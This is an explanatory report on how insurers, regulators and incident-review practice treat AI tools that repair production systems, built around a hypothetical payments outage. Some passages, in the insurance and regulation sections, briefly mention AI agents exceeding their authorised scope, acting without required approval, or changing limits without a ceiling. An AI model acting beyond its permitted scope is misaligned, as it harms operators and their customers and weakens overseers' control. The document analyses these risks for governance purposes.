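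The insurer Berkley's "Absolute" AI exclusion, designed for D&O and E&O policies (Jones Day, 2026), is a greater threat to the processor. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* adds that this includes use "by any person or entity". A processor that had never bought an AI tool could lose its cover because a contractor used one. The D&O version also excludes claims over a company's statements about AI (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, 2025), so the processor would probably have no cover for the shareholder claim either.

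An insurer can restrict AI losses in one type of policy and cover them in another. Rough Notes lists AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE alongside Berkley as insurers that have developed AI restrictions. But QBE told Claims Journal that its cyber policies still cover conventional cyber incidents that AI causes, and most cyber insurers are clarifying their wording instead of excluding AI.

It is unclear how many customers have these exclusions in their policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports strong interest but notes that how widely they are used may not be clear until policies come up for renewal. The boldest claims come from people with a commercial interest. George Lewin-Smith, who expected 95% of insurers to adopt the ISO forms immediately, co-founded Testudo, which sells the cover those forms remove. Erin Kenneally,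 whose company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risks, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that insurers are removing AI cover faster than they add it.

### Policies that cover AI failures expressly

Other insurers now explicitly cover AI failures. Cowbell's policy for small and medium-sized American businesses is the closest match to AI-generated fixes. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports that the policy covers both a company's own losses and claims against it. The trigger is an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without required approval or producing "inaccurate or unsafe outputs". The PocketOS agent exceeded its scope, and the processor's tool gave unsafe advice, so both could qualify. An operator could much more easily prove that an agent exceeded its scope or acted without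 approval if it had written down what the agent was allowed to do. Cowbell sells the policy on a non-admitted basis, which generally means that state guarantee funds won't pay claims if the insurer fails.

Testudo's policy covers third parties' financial losses from negligent errors in AI outputs, and Testudo promises not to require time-consuming audits. It does not insure companies that sell generative AI tools or adapt models to build them, because it expects those companies to be covered by their technology errors and omissions (E&O) policies. The processor could apply for Testudo's policy, but its AI supplier would be ineligible and, if its E&O policy has an exclusion like Berkley's, would not be protected by that policy either.

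Stricter insurers test the AI before covering it. Armilla, which sells cover through the Lloyd's of London market, assesses a model and can pay if its performance later falls well below the tested level. This helps when a model gets worse, but not when it gave bad advice about retries from the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, ties its insurance to a certification called AIUC-1, which requires independent tests of the AI agent. Harbor, another startup, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

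Insurance sold as "AI cover" may not include outages. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that the insurer CFC put its new AI cover inside an intellectual property policy, which is unlikely to help after a failed repair.

### Why insurers fear correlated losses

Insurers have few past AI claims to base prices on, but they could learn the average cost over time. Correlated losses are a harder problem. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that passes a whole run of defective goods and produces thousands of identical claims at once. An AI repair tool could also produce many claims at once if it gave many users the same faulty fix.

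Suppose one insurer covers all 500 of the AI supplier's customers, each with a 0.1% chance per year of a $3 million outage, as before. The outages could be independent, or they could all come from the same bad update, in which case either every customer has an outage or none does.

| | Independent outages | One shared outage |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
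| Chance of a year with no claims | 60.6% | 99.9% |
| Chance that claims exceed $12 million | 0.017% | 0.1% |
| Claims if every customer has an outage | $1.5 billion, but almost impossible | $1.5 billion |

If outages are independent, $12 million is enough to pay every claim in all but about one year in 5,900. An insurer with that amount would look very profitable for years if the outages were shared, but could pay each customer only $24,000 when one occurred.

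Most real risks lie between these extremes. If *n* customers each have a probability *p* of losing *L*, and ρ is the correlation between any two customers' outages, the standard deviation of total claims is

σ = L√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

Here σ rises from $2.1 million when ρ is 0 to $5.2 million when ρ is 0.01 and $47.4 million when ρ is 1. A correlation too small to notice in a few years of records can therefore more than double the uncertainty.

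Insuring customers of many AI suppliers spreads risk less than it seems to, because several suppliers may use the same model. A slowdown at a large cloud provider may also overload hundreds of databases in the same minute, and one model may wrongly recommend retries for all of them. But a repair tool that responds to each customer's circumstances should make fewer identical mistakes than an update sent to everyone, and staged releases would also help.

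Insurers can limit what they pay for any single event or buy reinsurance instead of excluding AI altogether. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions specifically for systemic events. Such an exclusion would leave the processor covered for an isolated bad fix but not for one that hit hundreds of companies.

### The nuclear precedent

American insurers faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers could not cover the worst possible accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the Act channelled liability, made insurance compulsory and provided government money for losses beyond what private insurance covered.

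Each reactor site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor's owner contributes up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps liability at that total, and Congress decides what to do about any further loss. Since each owner may have to pay for another's accident, they all have a reason to care about safety at each other's reactors.

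*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues for applying a version of this to the most advanced AI. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophic events, up to a limit, and would have to insure against them. Victims would know whom to sue, and the insurer would have money to pay them and a reason to monitor the developer. Experience with nuclear insurance is somewhat encouraging. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurers put considerable effort into pricing each reactor site accurately and that the business has been profitable, although policy limits protect them from the largest losses.

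*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that people may disagree about what counts as an insurable "AI incident" and how much cover each level of severity requires. A failed AI-generated fix may be harder to recognise than a release of radiation because it may look like any other outage, as the dispute over the bank failures of November 2026 showed.

Shared contributions would also be harder for AI suppliers to afford. Suppose 50 of them joined such a scheme, each with $20 million of private insurance and $30 million in annual revenue. If one supplier's update caused $1.5 billion in losses, its insurance would cover $20 million and the 50 members would split the remaining $1.48 billion. Each would owe $29.6 million, nearly a year's revenue. Large model developers could pay more, but there are few of them, and a flaw common to their models could make several liable at once. With a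 cap, victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above it.

The payments outage is far too small for a catastrophe scheme, so the processor would still depend on ordinary insurance.

### What the processor would still have to pay

Suppose the processor has a tech E&O policy with a $2 million limit and a $100,000 retention, and spends $250,000 on lawyers if the bank claims damages. Assume the insurer accepts payment processing as a technology service. The table leaves out any money from the AI supplier.

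| What the bank can claim | Processor's total cost | Insurer pays | Processor bears | Processor bears with an absolute AI exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service credit only | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Damages up to the cap, excluding lost revenue | $1,050,000 | $950,000 | $100,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Damages up to the cap, including lost revenue | $2,650,000 | $2,000,000 | $650,000 | $2,650,000 |
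| Damages without a cap | $3,250,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,250,000 | $3,250,000 |

The exclusion can cost the processor up to $2 million. A higher limit would help in the last two rows, but only if the policy covers AI-generated fixes. The processor should therefore compare its policy with its contracts before it lets the tool change anything. If the insurer insists on an absolute exclusion, a dedicated AI policy might cover the excluded losses, provided that its limit is high enough and it applies both to advice that an engineer approved and to actions the tool took alone.

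## What regulators require of operators that use AI to repair their systems

Regulators can make the processor and the bank explain the payments outage, change their procedures and pay fines, even if no customer sues. Insurance often won't cover the fines. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), for example, forbids financial firms to insure themselves against its penalties. The fines also don't compensate the café for its lost sales.

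Regulators in very different industries let operators delegate work but still hold them accountable for it. American nuclear regulations let a plant's owner delegate its quality assurance programme to contractors, but the owner must "retain responsibility for the program". In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter from the European Central Bank (ECB) to the chief executives of the euro area's largest banks, Buch (2026) calls the banks "fully accountable" for risks from outsourced technology.

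The rule has no exception for AI. An operator must show the regulator how it controlled the change, and saying that the tool chose the retries isn't enough. Industries differ mainly in how much the operator must know about a change before making it. This matters most for an *unexplained fix*, which is a fix that appears to work, or that somebody applied, although nobody can fully explain why the AI chose it or how it takes effect. Some rules tolerate one of these gaps in knowledge but not the other.

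### Change control under DORA

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment institutions and most other financial firms since January 2025, with simpler rules for the smallest firms. If the payments case happened in the EU, both the bank and the processor would have to comply.

DORA gives a firm's board "ultimate responsibility" for the risks of its information and communication technology. Board members must keep their knowledge current enough to assess those risks, so they can't leave an AI repair tool entirely to the engineers. Regulators may also penalise individual board members, under conditions that each country sets (Few-Wiegratz, 2026, *DORA Management Body Requirements*).

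Every change to a firm's systems must be "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". This covers a changed retry limit as much as a new program. A more detailed European Union technical standard lists what the procedure has to include:

- The people who approve a change must be independent of those who request it and those who carry it out.
- The firm must document the purpose, scope and expected outcome.
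- It must have a plan for aborting the change or recovering from it.
- It may handle emergency changes faster, with adequate safeguards, but must document, reassess and approve them afterwards.

Independence is the hardest of these requirements to apply to an AI tool. In the payments case, the tool proposed and carried out the change, and the engineer approved it. The approval looks independent, but much less so if the engineer had asked the tool for a remedy, or if one team both manages the tool and approves its proposals. In autonomous mode, nobody approves the individual change. The operator could argue that somebody independent had approved the whole class of changes in advance, but the standard doesn't settle whether that is enough.

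Under the emergency procedure, a 90-second approval isn't automatically a breach. The processor would still struggle to show adequate safeguards if its tool could raise the retry limit without a ceiling. An operator that labelled all 200 of its tool's monthly fixes as emergencies would also have trouble explaining why.

For code patches, the standard requires source code review with static testing, which examines the code without running it, and dynamic testing, which runs it. In *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, likewise expects firms to test material changes before deployment and have a way to roll them back.

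A firm could meet these requirements without fully understanding a fix, as long as the fix passes its tests, can be reversed and has the expected result. The firm has to document what the change is for and what it should do, but not why the tool selected it over the alternatives. However, DORA separately requires firms to identify and address the root causes of incidents. If a restart clears an alarm and nobody looks for the fault, the restart may be an acceptable change but the firm may still be in breach.

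DORA also requires the contract with the AI supplier to describe the service and oblige the supplier to help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance. If the tool supports a critical function such as payments, the operator and its regulator must have the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and the operator needs a plan for leaving the supplier. These terms would give the processor access to evidence that it might otherwise have to sue for. But DORA doesn't require the supplier to guarantee its fixes or accept a higher liability cap, so the processor could comply fully and still recover at most $60,000.

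Some suppliers also answer to regulators directly. In November 2025, the European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, designated 19 technology companies as critical to the financial system. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The agencies have since begun adding AI risks to their method for examining these companies.

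### Reporting deadlines and root causes

Under DORA, a financial firm must report a major incident to its regulator. An outage of a critical service normally counts as major if it crosses two of the regulation's thresholds, which include more than two hours of downtime and disruption to more than 10% of the service's usual daily transactions. A five-hour payments outage would probably cross both.

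Suppose payments stop at 2 p.m., the processor classifies the incident as major at 4.30 p.m., and payments resume at 7 p.m. The processor must send an initial notification within four hours of the classification, by 8.30 p.m. Delaying the classification gains it little, because the notification is also due within 24 hours of the processor becoming aware of the incident. It must send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the notification and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate one. If the outage affects the bank's financial interests, the processor must also tell the bank without undue delay.

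The first two deadlines don't require a full explanation, which is sensible because the processor may not yet know that the retries overloaded the database. The final report has to state the root cause. On the standard form, a firm can select one or more broad categories, including process failure, system malfunction and human error, but none is designed for a bad decision by an AI tool. If the processor selected only "human error" because the engineer clicked Approve, its report would have the same weakness as Amazon's "user error" explanation, and the regulator wouldn't learn about the missing ceiling.

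American banks must notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred. The rule covers more than attacks, although it refers to "computer-security" incidents. One example the regulators gave is a failed system change that causes a widespread outage. A company that provides services to banks must tell its bank customers as soon as possible about a disruption likely to last four hours or more. The payments outage would qualify. Unlike DORA, this rule doesn't require a later report on the root cause.

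### Senior managers and the TSB migration

Britain's senior managers regime makes named executives answerable for particular parts of a bank. If something goes wrong in an executive's area, the regulator can penalise them personally, but only if it shows that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime applies mainly to banks, insurers and investment firms, so executives at a stand-alone payments processor would usually be outside it.

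The best-known technology case concerns TSB, a British bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but the platform failed in use. Many of the bank's 5.2 million customers couldn't reach their accounts, all 550 branches had problems, and service didn't fully return to normal until December. A review by the law firm Slaughter and May found that TSB had tested only one of the platform's two data centres properly. In December 2022, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB £48.65 million. By then the bank had paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

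In April 2023, the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer during the migration, £81,620. The platform belonged to SABIS, a company in TSB's group that relied on dozens of other suppliers. The PRA found that Abarca hadn't made sure that TSB kept checking SABIS's ability to do the work or got enough assurance that SABIS was ready. SABIS had confirmed its readiness in writing before the launch, but parts of that confirmation only described what SABIS expected its suppliers to achieve.

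Abarca's failure was to rely on a supplier's assurances without testing them. He didn't write the faulty configuration, and the PRA didn't need to show that he understood it. An executive who connects an AI repair tool to a bank's payments could be in the same position if the only evidence of the tool's reliability comes from the company that sells it. Reasonable steps would include replaying the bank's past incidents, limiting what the tool can change, and checking the tool again when the supplier replaces the model.

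This is close to Thompson's proposal to name the person responsible for a system's design before anything fails. It also partly protects the on-call engineer, because the regulator starts with the executive. The protection is only partial because most bank employees must follow separate conduct rules, including a duty to act with due skill, care and diligence. The regime can also encourage executives to collect paperwork showing that they took reasonable steps, without making the system safer.

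### American banks and agentic AI

American bank regulators have taken a less direct approach. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Model Risk Management* with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaces guidance from 2011 and covers how banks should test and monitor the models they rely on, but it leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

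Even without that sentence, the guidance would be a poor fit for a repair tool. It defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower defaults. A tool that writes a patch or restarts a database doesn't produce such an estimate. The guidance also isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it.

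Regulators can still criticise a bank's weak risk management if it leads to unsafe or unsound practices or breaks the law (KPMG, 2026). *SR 26-2 lands*, a post by Roval AI, which sells AI governance software, points out that the guidance tells banks to use their own governance practices to decide on controls for the tools it leaves out. If a bank's AI agent stopped payments, the bank would therefore have to defend controls it had designed itself, with little official indication of what would have been enough.

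An opinion article in American Banker argues that the agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance because it changes too quickly for a fixed framework, not because governance doesn't apply to it. That is plausible, since the agencies said they would ask banks for information about agentic AI. In *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in October that three US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite course from the agencies' guidance.

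#### Knight Capital's rollback

Long before AI agents existed, American regulators punished Knight Capital, one of the largest stock traders in the United States, for a badly controlled software change. In the summer of 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003, and the eighth server still had that function. When trading opened on 1 August, the setting activated the function there, and it sent out orders without accounting for earlier ones that had already been filled.

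Knight's engineers didn't know the cause and tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This brought back the old function on those servers too, while incoming orders still carried the setting that activated it. If orders were spread evenly across the eight servers, the rollback raised the share reaching the faulty function from one in eight to all of them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades and lost over $460 million.

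The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Knight $12 million in 2013. It found that the firm had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and that its controls were inadequate to stop erroneous orders from reaching the market. The trading loss had forced Knight to seek a rescue within days, and the fine was under 3% of that loss, so it added little to the financial incentive to be careful. The SEC's published order was more useful, because other firms could learn from it in detail how the repair had failed.

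People made every decision at Knight, but an AI agent could easily have made the same decision to undo the latest release, which is a standard remedy. GuardedAct's formula would have let a configuration rollback run without review. A rollback is safe only if the older version still works with everything that has changed around it, so an operator has to test its rollbacks as well as its fixes.

### Rules for changes that could endanger people

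Regulators of safety-critical industries often require an operator to show what a change could do before making it. Many of their rules distinguish between restoring a system to its approved state and altering it. An AI repair tool can do both, sometimes in the same incident.

#### Nuclear plants

Under the regulation 10 CFR 50.59, the owner of an American nuclear plant may need a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before changing equipment or procedures described in the plant's safety analysis. The owner needs one if the change would alter the technical specifications in the plant's licence or meet any of eight criteria. Four of the criteria cover changes that would more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of accidents, or the likelihood or consequences of equipment malfunctions. Two cover changes that could create a new type of accident or a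 malfunction with a different result. The last two protect the design limits on the barriers that contain radioactive material, and the calculation methods used in the safety analysis.

Suppose an AI tool writes a patch for the software that controls water flow to a nuclear plant's steam generators. The patch stops a false alarm and passes every test, but nobody can explain how it works. The plant's owner would have to document why the patch can't cause a malfunction with a result that the plant's safety analysis hasn't covered, and successful tests alone are weak evidence for that. The patch therefore shouldn't pass the owner's review, and the NRC would be unlikely to approve it through a license amendment either.

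The owner doesn't have to explain why the AI proposed the patch. If engineers can work out exactly what the code does, where the idea came from doesn't matter under the eight criteria. Maintenance that returns equipment to its approved design follows a different rule, so reinstalling the previous software would be much easier. A 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations throughout, so the wording of the eight criteria may change.

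#### The power grid

Companies that run the North American power grid must follow the CIP security standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). A company must check for new security patches for the systems these standards cover at least every 35 days. It then has 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk without it.

For these systems, a company also keeps a baseline record of the operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. It must authorise and document any change to the baseline, work out beforehand which security controls the change could affect, and verify afterwards that they still work. For the most important control centres, it must also test the change first, normally in a test environment that resembles the live one.

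An unexplained fix could pass, because these rules depend on authorisation and test results and don't require anyone to understand why a change works. They also focus on security, and a patch could leave every security control intact but still make the control software display the wrong load on a power line. The baseline doesn't include every setting, so changing a single number, like the retry limit in the payments case, might not count as a deviation or trigger the rules, even if the change were dangerous. Grid companies do have other reliability duties.

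#### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices mainly through their manufacturers. If a device reached the market through the FDA's most common route, its manufacturer generally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer usually doesn't need clearance for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity or only returns the device to its most recently cleared specifications.

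A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan must describe the specific changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one, provided that it follows the plan.

An emergency repair that an AI improvises would rarely fit a plan, because nobody could have described it beforehand. A narrow class of repairs might fit. For example, a manufacturer could specify that an AI tool may adjust a heart monitor's alarm threshold within a fixed range, as long as the monitor still detects a set share of dangerous rhythms in a standard test. The FDA would then rely on measured performance, so the manufacturer might not have to explain why one threshold works better than another.

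The FDA's rules for device changes don't normally apply to a hospital's billing or scheduling software, or to the network that connects its medical devices. An AI tool could reconfigure that network and cut off a ward's monitors without changing the monitors themselves.

#### Aviation software

Aircraft makers usually show that their software is acceptable by following DO-178C, an industry standard that American and European regulators recognise. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. At the most demanding levels, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to a requirement. For level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

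After a change, engineers analyse which other parts of the software it could affect and repeat the relevant checks. A patch that nobody understands can't pass at the demanding levels, because nobody could say which requirement each part of it serves. The mruby patch, which stopped a crash without correcting its cause, would also have had difficulty passing, because a reviewer tracing the added check back to a requirement might have asked why the compiler was still producing bad instructions.

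Under DO-178C, an AI can write a patch for aircraft software. The standard calls for separate approval of a software tool when the tool replaces a required step and nobody checks its output. If engineers check the AI's code as thoroughly as a colleague's, they don't have to explain the model that produced it. Checking the code takes far longer than a minute or two, but the software doesn't need repairs during a flight because aircraft carry backup systems and crews have procedures for failures.

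The table compares how an unexplained fix would fare under each set of rules.

| Rules | Nobody knows why the AI chose the fix | Nobody knows how the fix works |
|---|---|---|
| EU finance (DORA) | Can pass | Can pass if tested, but the firm must still find the root cause of the incident |
| US power grid (NERC CIP) | Can pass | Can pass if security controls still work |
| US medical devices (FDA) | Can pass | Might pass within an approved plan |
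| US nuclear plants (10 CFR 50.59) | Can pass | Should fail if it affects the plant's safety analysis |
| Critical aviation software (DO-178C) | Can pass | Fails |

The strictest of these rules require somebody to understand the fix, but none requires an operator to explain the AI's reasoning. This is reasonable, because they don't require a human engineer to explain how they thought of a fix either. An operator can therefore use an opaque model for safety-critical repairs if people can understand and check its fixes.

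### When the EU AI Act treats a repair tool as high-risk

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI tool itself as well as the changes the tool makes. Its strictest duties for ordinary AI systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, the classification depends on whether the tool is a "safety component". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission would apply this test.

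According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system must meet three conditions to be high-risk. Its supplier must intend it as a safety component. The use must concern road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. And the operator's government must have formally designated it as a critical entity. The same tool can therefore be high-risk at one electricity company and not at another. An operator doesn't have to tell its supplier that it is a critical entity, but it can demand a compliant product when buying.

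The draft treats an AI system that looks for anomalies in an electricity grid's power load, stability or shutdown procedures as high-risk. It excludes from that category systems that manage trouble tickets or optimise a cloud provider's network, and those used only for cybersecurity. On this reading, most tools that restart cloud servers or adjust request limits would not be high-risk. The payments tool wouldn't be either, because payment processing isn't on the list of infrastructure.

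The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, supports a narrow reading by excluding systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, efficiency or convenience. However, the exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A repair tool sold to make an electricity company's engineers more efficient could therefore be covered if a bad fix might disable the grid's protective equipment. It is unclear how this limit applies to a security patching tool, which the draft guidelines exclude, if one faulty patch could do the same.

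A high-risk tool must record events automatically, and the operator must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The tool must also let the people overseeing it understand its limits, resist automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The operator must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are close to the conditions for a real approval, and an Approve button alone wouldn't meet them. A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported within two days. The Act's right to an explanation, which lets people ask how a high-risk system influenced certain decisions about them, doesn't cover AI in critical infrastructure.

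An operator that adapts a general-purpose repair tool for a high-risk use becomes the tool's "provider" under the Act and also takes on the supplier's duties. The original supplier must then hand over technical documentation and disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn the tool into a high-risk system. A supplier could put that restriction in its standard terms, and an electricity company that ignored it would have all the provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

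None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other uses the Act lists (originally August 2026), and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A tool already in use by December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030. As under the product liability directive, it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change.

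### Faster patches against tested ones

These rules require careful change, but supervisors have also been telling banks to change their systems faster. In May 2026, the ECB called banks together to discuss flaws that Anthropic's Mythos and similar models could find. The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws* reports the message from Frank Elderson, a senior ECB supervisor, as "patch faster". AI can now reverse-engineer a published patch within minutes, so every day a bank spends testing the patch gives attackers another day to use the flaw. By comparison, the grid standards allow up to 70 days from one patch check to the deadline for installing the patch or writing a plan.

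Banks warned that faster patching would reduce availability somewhat. Later that month, in *Frontier AI* (2026), a letter to the ECB, the large banks' lobby group AFME asked supervisors to accept more downtime while firms patched their systems. It also asked the ECB to delay inspections, cancel a questionnaire, and announce any change of approach privately to avoid undermining public confidence. There is a reasonable case for tolerating planned interruptions, but the request for privacy is harder to defend. Customers can't prepare if they don't know that their bank may be unavailable more often, as thousands of Americans found in the outages of November 2026.

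The ECB gave the banks part of what they wanted in July, when Buch postponed the questionnaire to February 2027 and offered to consider other adjustments case by case. Banks had to submit plans by 31 October for faster patching and stronger defences. But the letter didn't relax the testing rules. It calls for change procedures that allow rapid repair "while maintaining operational stability", enough staff to run them, and human oversight of AI tools that scan for flaws. It also recommends writing these arrangements into suppliers' contracts. This matters because a processor that has promised 99.95% availability is still bound by that promise even if a supervisor tolerates downtime.

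The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (31 July 2026) goes further towards automation, suggesting that firms investigate automated patching for high-risk systems, with clear criteria for which patches qualify, sufficient testing, monitoring and a way to roll back. These suggestions are only examples and create no new requirements, so a bank that automates patching badly can't defend itself by saying that its supervisors told it to automate.

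The right balance between speed and testing depends on how exposed a system is, so the two conflict less than they appear to. Suppose a successful attack would cost a bank $20 million and an outage from a bad patch would cost it $3 million. If a day of testing reduces the chance of an outage from 2% to 0.5%, it saves an average of $45,000. The cost of waiting depends on the chance of a successful attack that day.

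| System | Chance of an attack during one day's delay | Expected cost of the delay | Expected saving from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public website | 0.5% | $100,000 | $45,000 |
| Internal accounting system | 0.02% | $4,000 | $45,000 |

With these invented figures, the bank should patch the website immediately but test the accounting patch before installing it. Patching immediately and testing first are equally good choices when the daily chance of an attack is 0.225%. A single deadline for all systems would lead a bank to install some patches too late and others too soon.

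Faster testing would help more than either choice. If automated tests could provide the same assurance in two hours, the delay would cost only about $8,300 even on the public website, and testing first would be better for both systems. This is a strong argument for paying for realistic test environments before buying a tool that writes more patches. The argument holds only if the tests are good enough, and the benchmark results for AI-written security patches give reason to doubt that.

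The European Supervisory Authorities suggest extending automated patching to disaster recovery and backup systems, so that attackers can't exploit old flaws there. They also say that backups shouldn't be exposed to the same risks as the systems they protect. A faulty patch installed on both at once would leave a bank without a working backup. The bank could patch its main systems first and its backups a day or two later, once the patch has worked under real traffic. The backups would remain vulnerable until then, so the bank would have to keep them isolated from the internet.

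## How to investigate a failure when the fix cannot be explained

After the payments outage, the processor's engineers will want to prevent another, and its regulator will expect a root cause in the final report. Both need an incident review. The usual review methods rely on people explaining why they acted as they did, so they work less well when an AI tool made one of the important choices.

### Timelines, causes and corrective actions

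In Amazon's "Correction of Error" reviews, according to AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)*, reviewers write a timeline that starts with whatever set off the problem, such as a bad release, even if nobody noticed until hours later. They must explain any gap of more than 10 to 15 minutes. Then they ask why the problem happened and keep asking why about each answer, for about five rounds. If they arrive at "human error", they must ask what made the error possible. The main result is a list of corrective actions, typically six to eight, each with a priority, an owner and a due date. Amazon says it reviews incidents this way whatever their effect on customers, and that it did so after its December 2025 interruption.

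In the payments case, reviewers can easily answer the first few "why" questions. Payments stopped because retries overloaded the database. The retries increased because the engineer approved a higher limit, and the engineer could do so because nobody had set a ceiling. But nobody at the processor can explain why the tool recommended more retries.

Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about outages, objects to Amazon's name for the process in *Why I don't like “Correction of Error”* (Surfing Complexity, 2025). Hochstein argues that large systems contain many undetected defects even when they are working, so a defect can't explain an outage by itself. Reviewers need to understand how the defect combined with other conditions, including working habits that usually succeed. Corrections can also backfire, because they tend to add constraints that people then work around. For example,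 if the processor required two engineers to approve every AI-generated fix without hiring more staff, the heavier workload could let more bad fixes through.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method called Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) that deals with some of these objections. It treats an accident as a failure of control. Investigators list every person, machine and organisation that should have kept the system within safe limits. For each one, they record its responsibilities, what it did, what information it had and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. For instance, the engineer may have thought it was worth retrying because the failures seemed brief and unrelated.

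MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns against "root cause seduction", the comforting belief that every accident has one cause. Investigators can nearly always find an operator's error, a poor management decision and a design flaw, so choosing one as the cause is fairly arbitrary. Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents* adds that investigators sometimes identify a cause but leave it out of their report because of office politics. For example, a report might not mention that a ceiling was missing if a senior manager had decided against having one.

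CAST takes much longer than asking why five times. Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?*, a summary of Leveson's handbook, suggests analysing fewer accidents in more depth. That is reasonable advice for an operator whose tool applies hundreds of fixes a month, as long as the operator doesn't choose only the accidents that are easy to investigate.

### Blameless review and its critics

Many software companies run blameless reviews. Google's *Postmortem Culture* asks reviewers to assume that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. The main reason, according to John Allspaw's Kitchen Soap post *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, is that engineers who expect punishment will keep quiet about what they did. Their managers then know less about how people work, and the failure is more likely to happen again. Google describes an engineer whose release took down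 a critical service for four minutes. He rolled it back immediately, and his colleagues gave him two bonuses and a round of applause.

A *just culture* tries to combine this openness with fair treatment of individuals. *Fostering a just culture in healthcare organizations* describes it as a way to reach a fair conclusion for the people involved in an incident. People disagree about what is fair. *Improving responses to safety incidents* contrasts the view that wrongdoers deserve sanctions with the concern that organisations blame people too readily. Some hospitals have used step-by-step tests to decide whether an employee was culpable. *Restorative Just Culture* says these tests typically end in warnings or suspensions, and proposes concentrating instead on repairing the harm and restoring trust.

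Critics think blamelessness has gone too far. Stay SaaSy's *Blameful Post-Mortems* argues that many software companies use it as an excuse for holding nobody accountable. Aviation needed blameless reviews because crashes are rare and terrible and a negligent employee could face criminal charges. A software team may review a five-minute outage every week, and nobody faces criminal charges for it. The post therefore argues that every incident is somebody's fault, even if that person faces no consequences. This includes an outside supplier's failure, because somebody chose the supplier. In medicine, *No Blame No Gain?* also argues for replacing a no-blame culture with a "responsibility culture".

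One reply is that everyone involved in a blameless review must give a full explanation, which is a large part of accountability. Allspaw denies that engineers get "off the hook", because they have to help prevent the next failure. Five-minute outages are also a poor comparison for failures at a hospital or a payments processor, which are more serious and where a candid account matters more.

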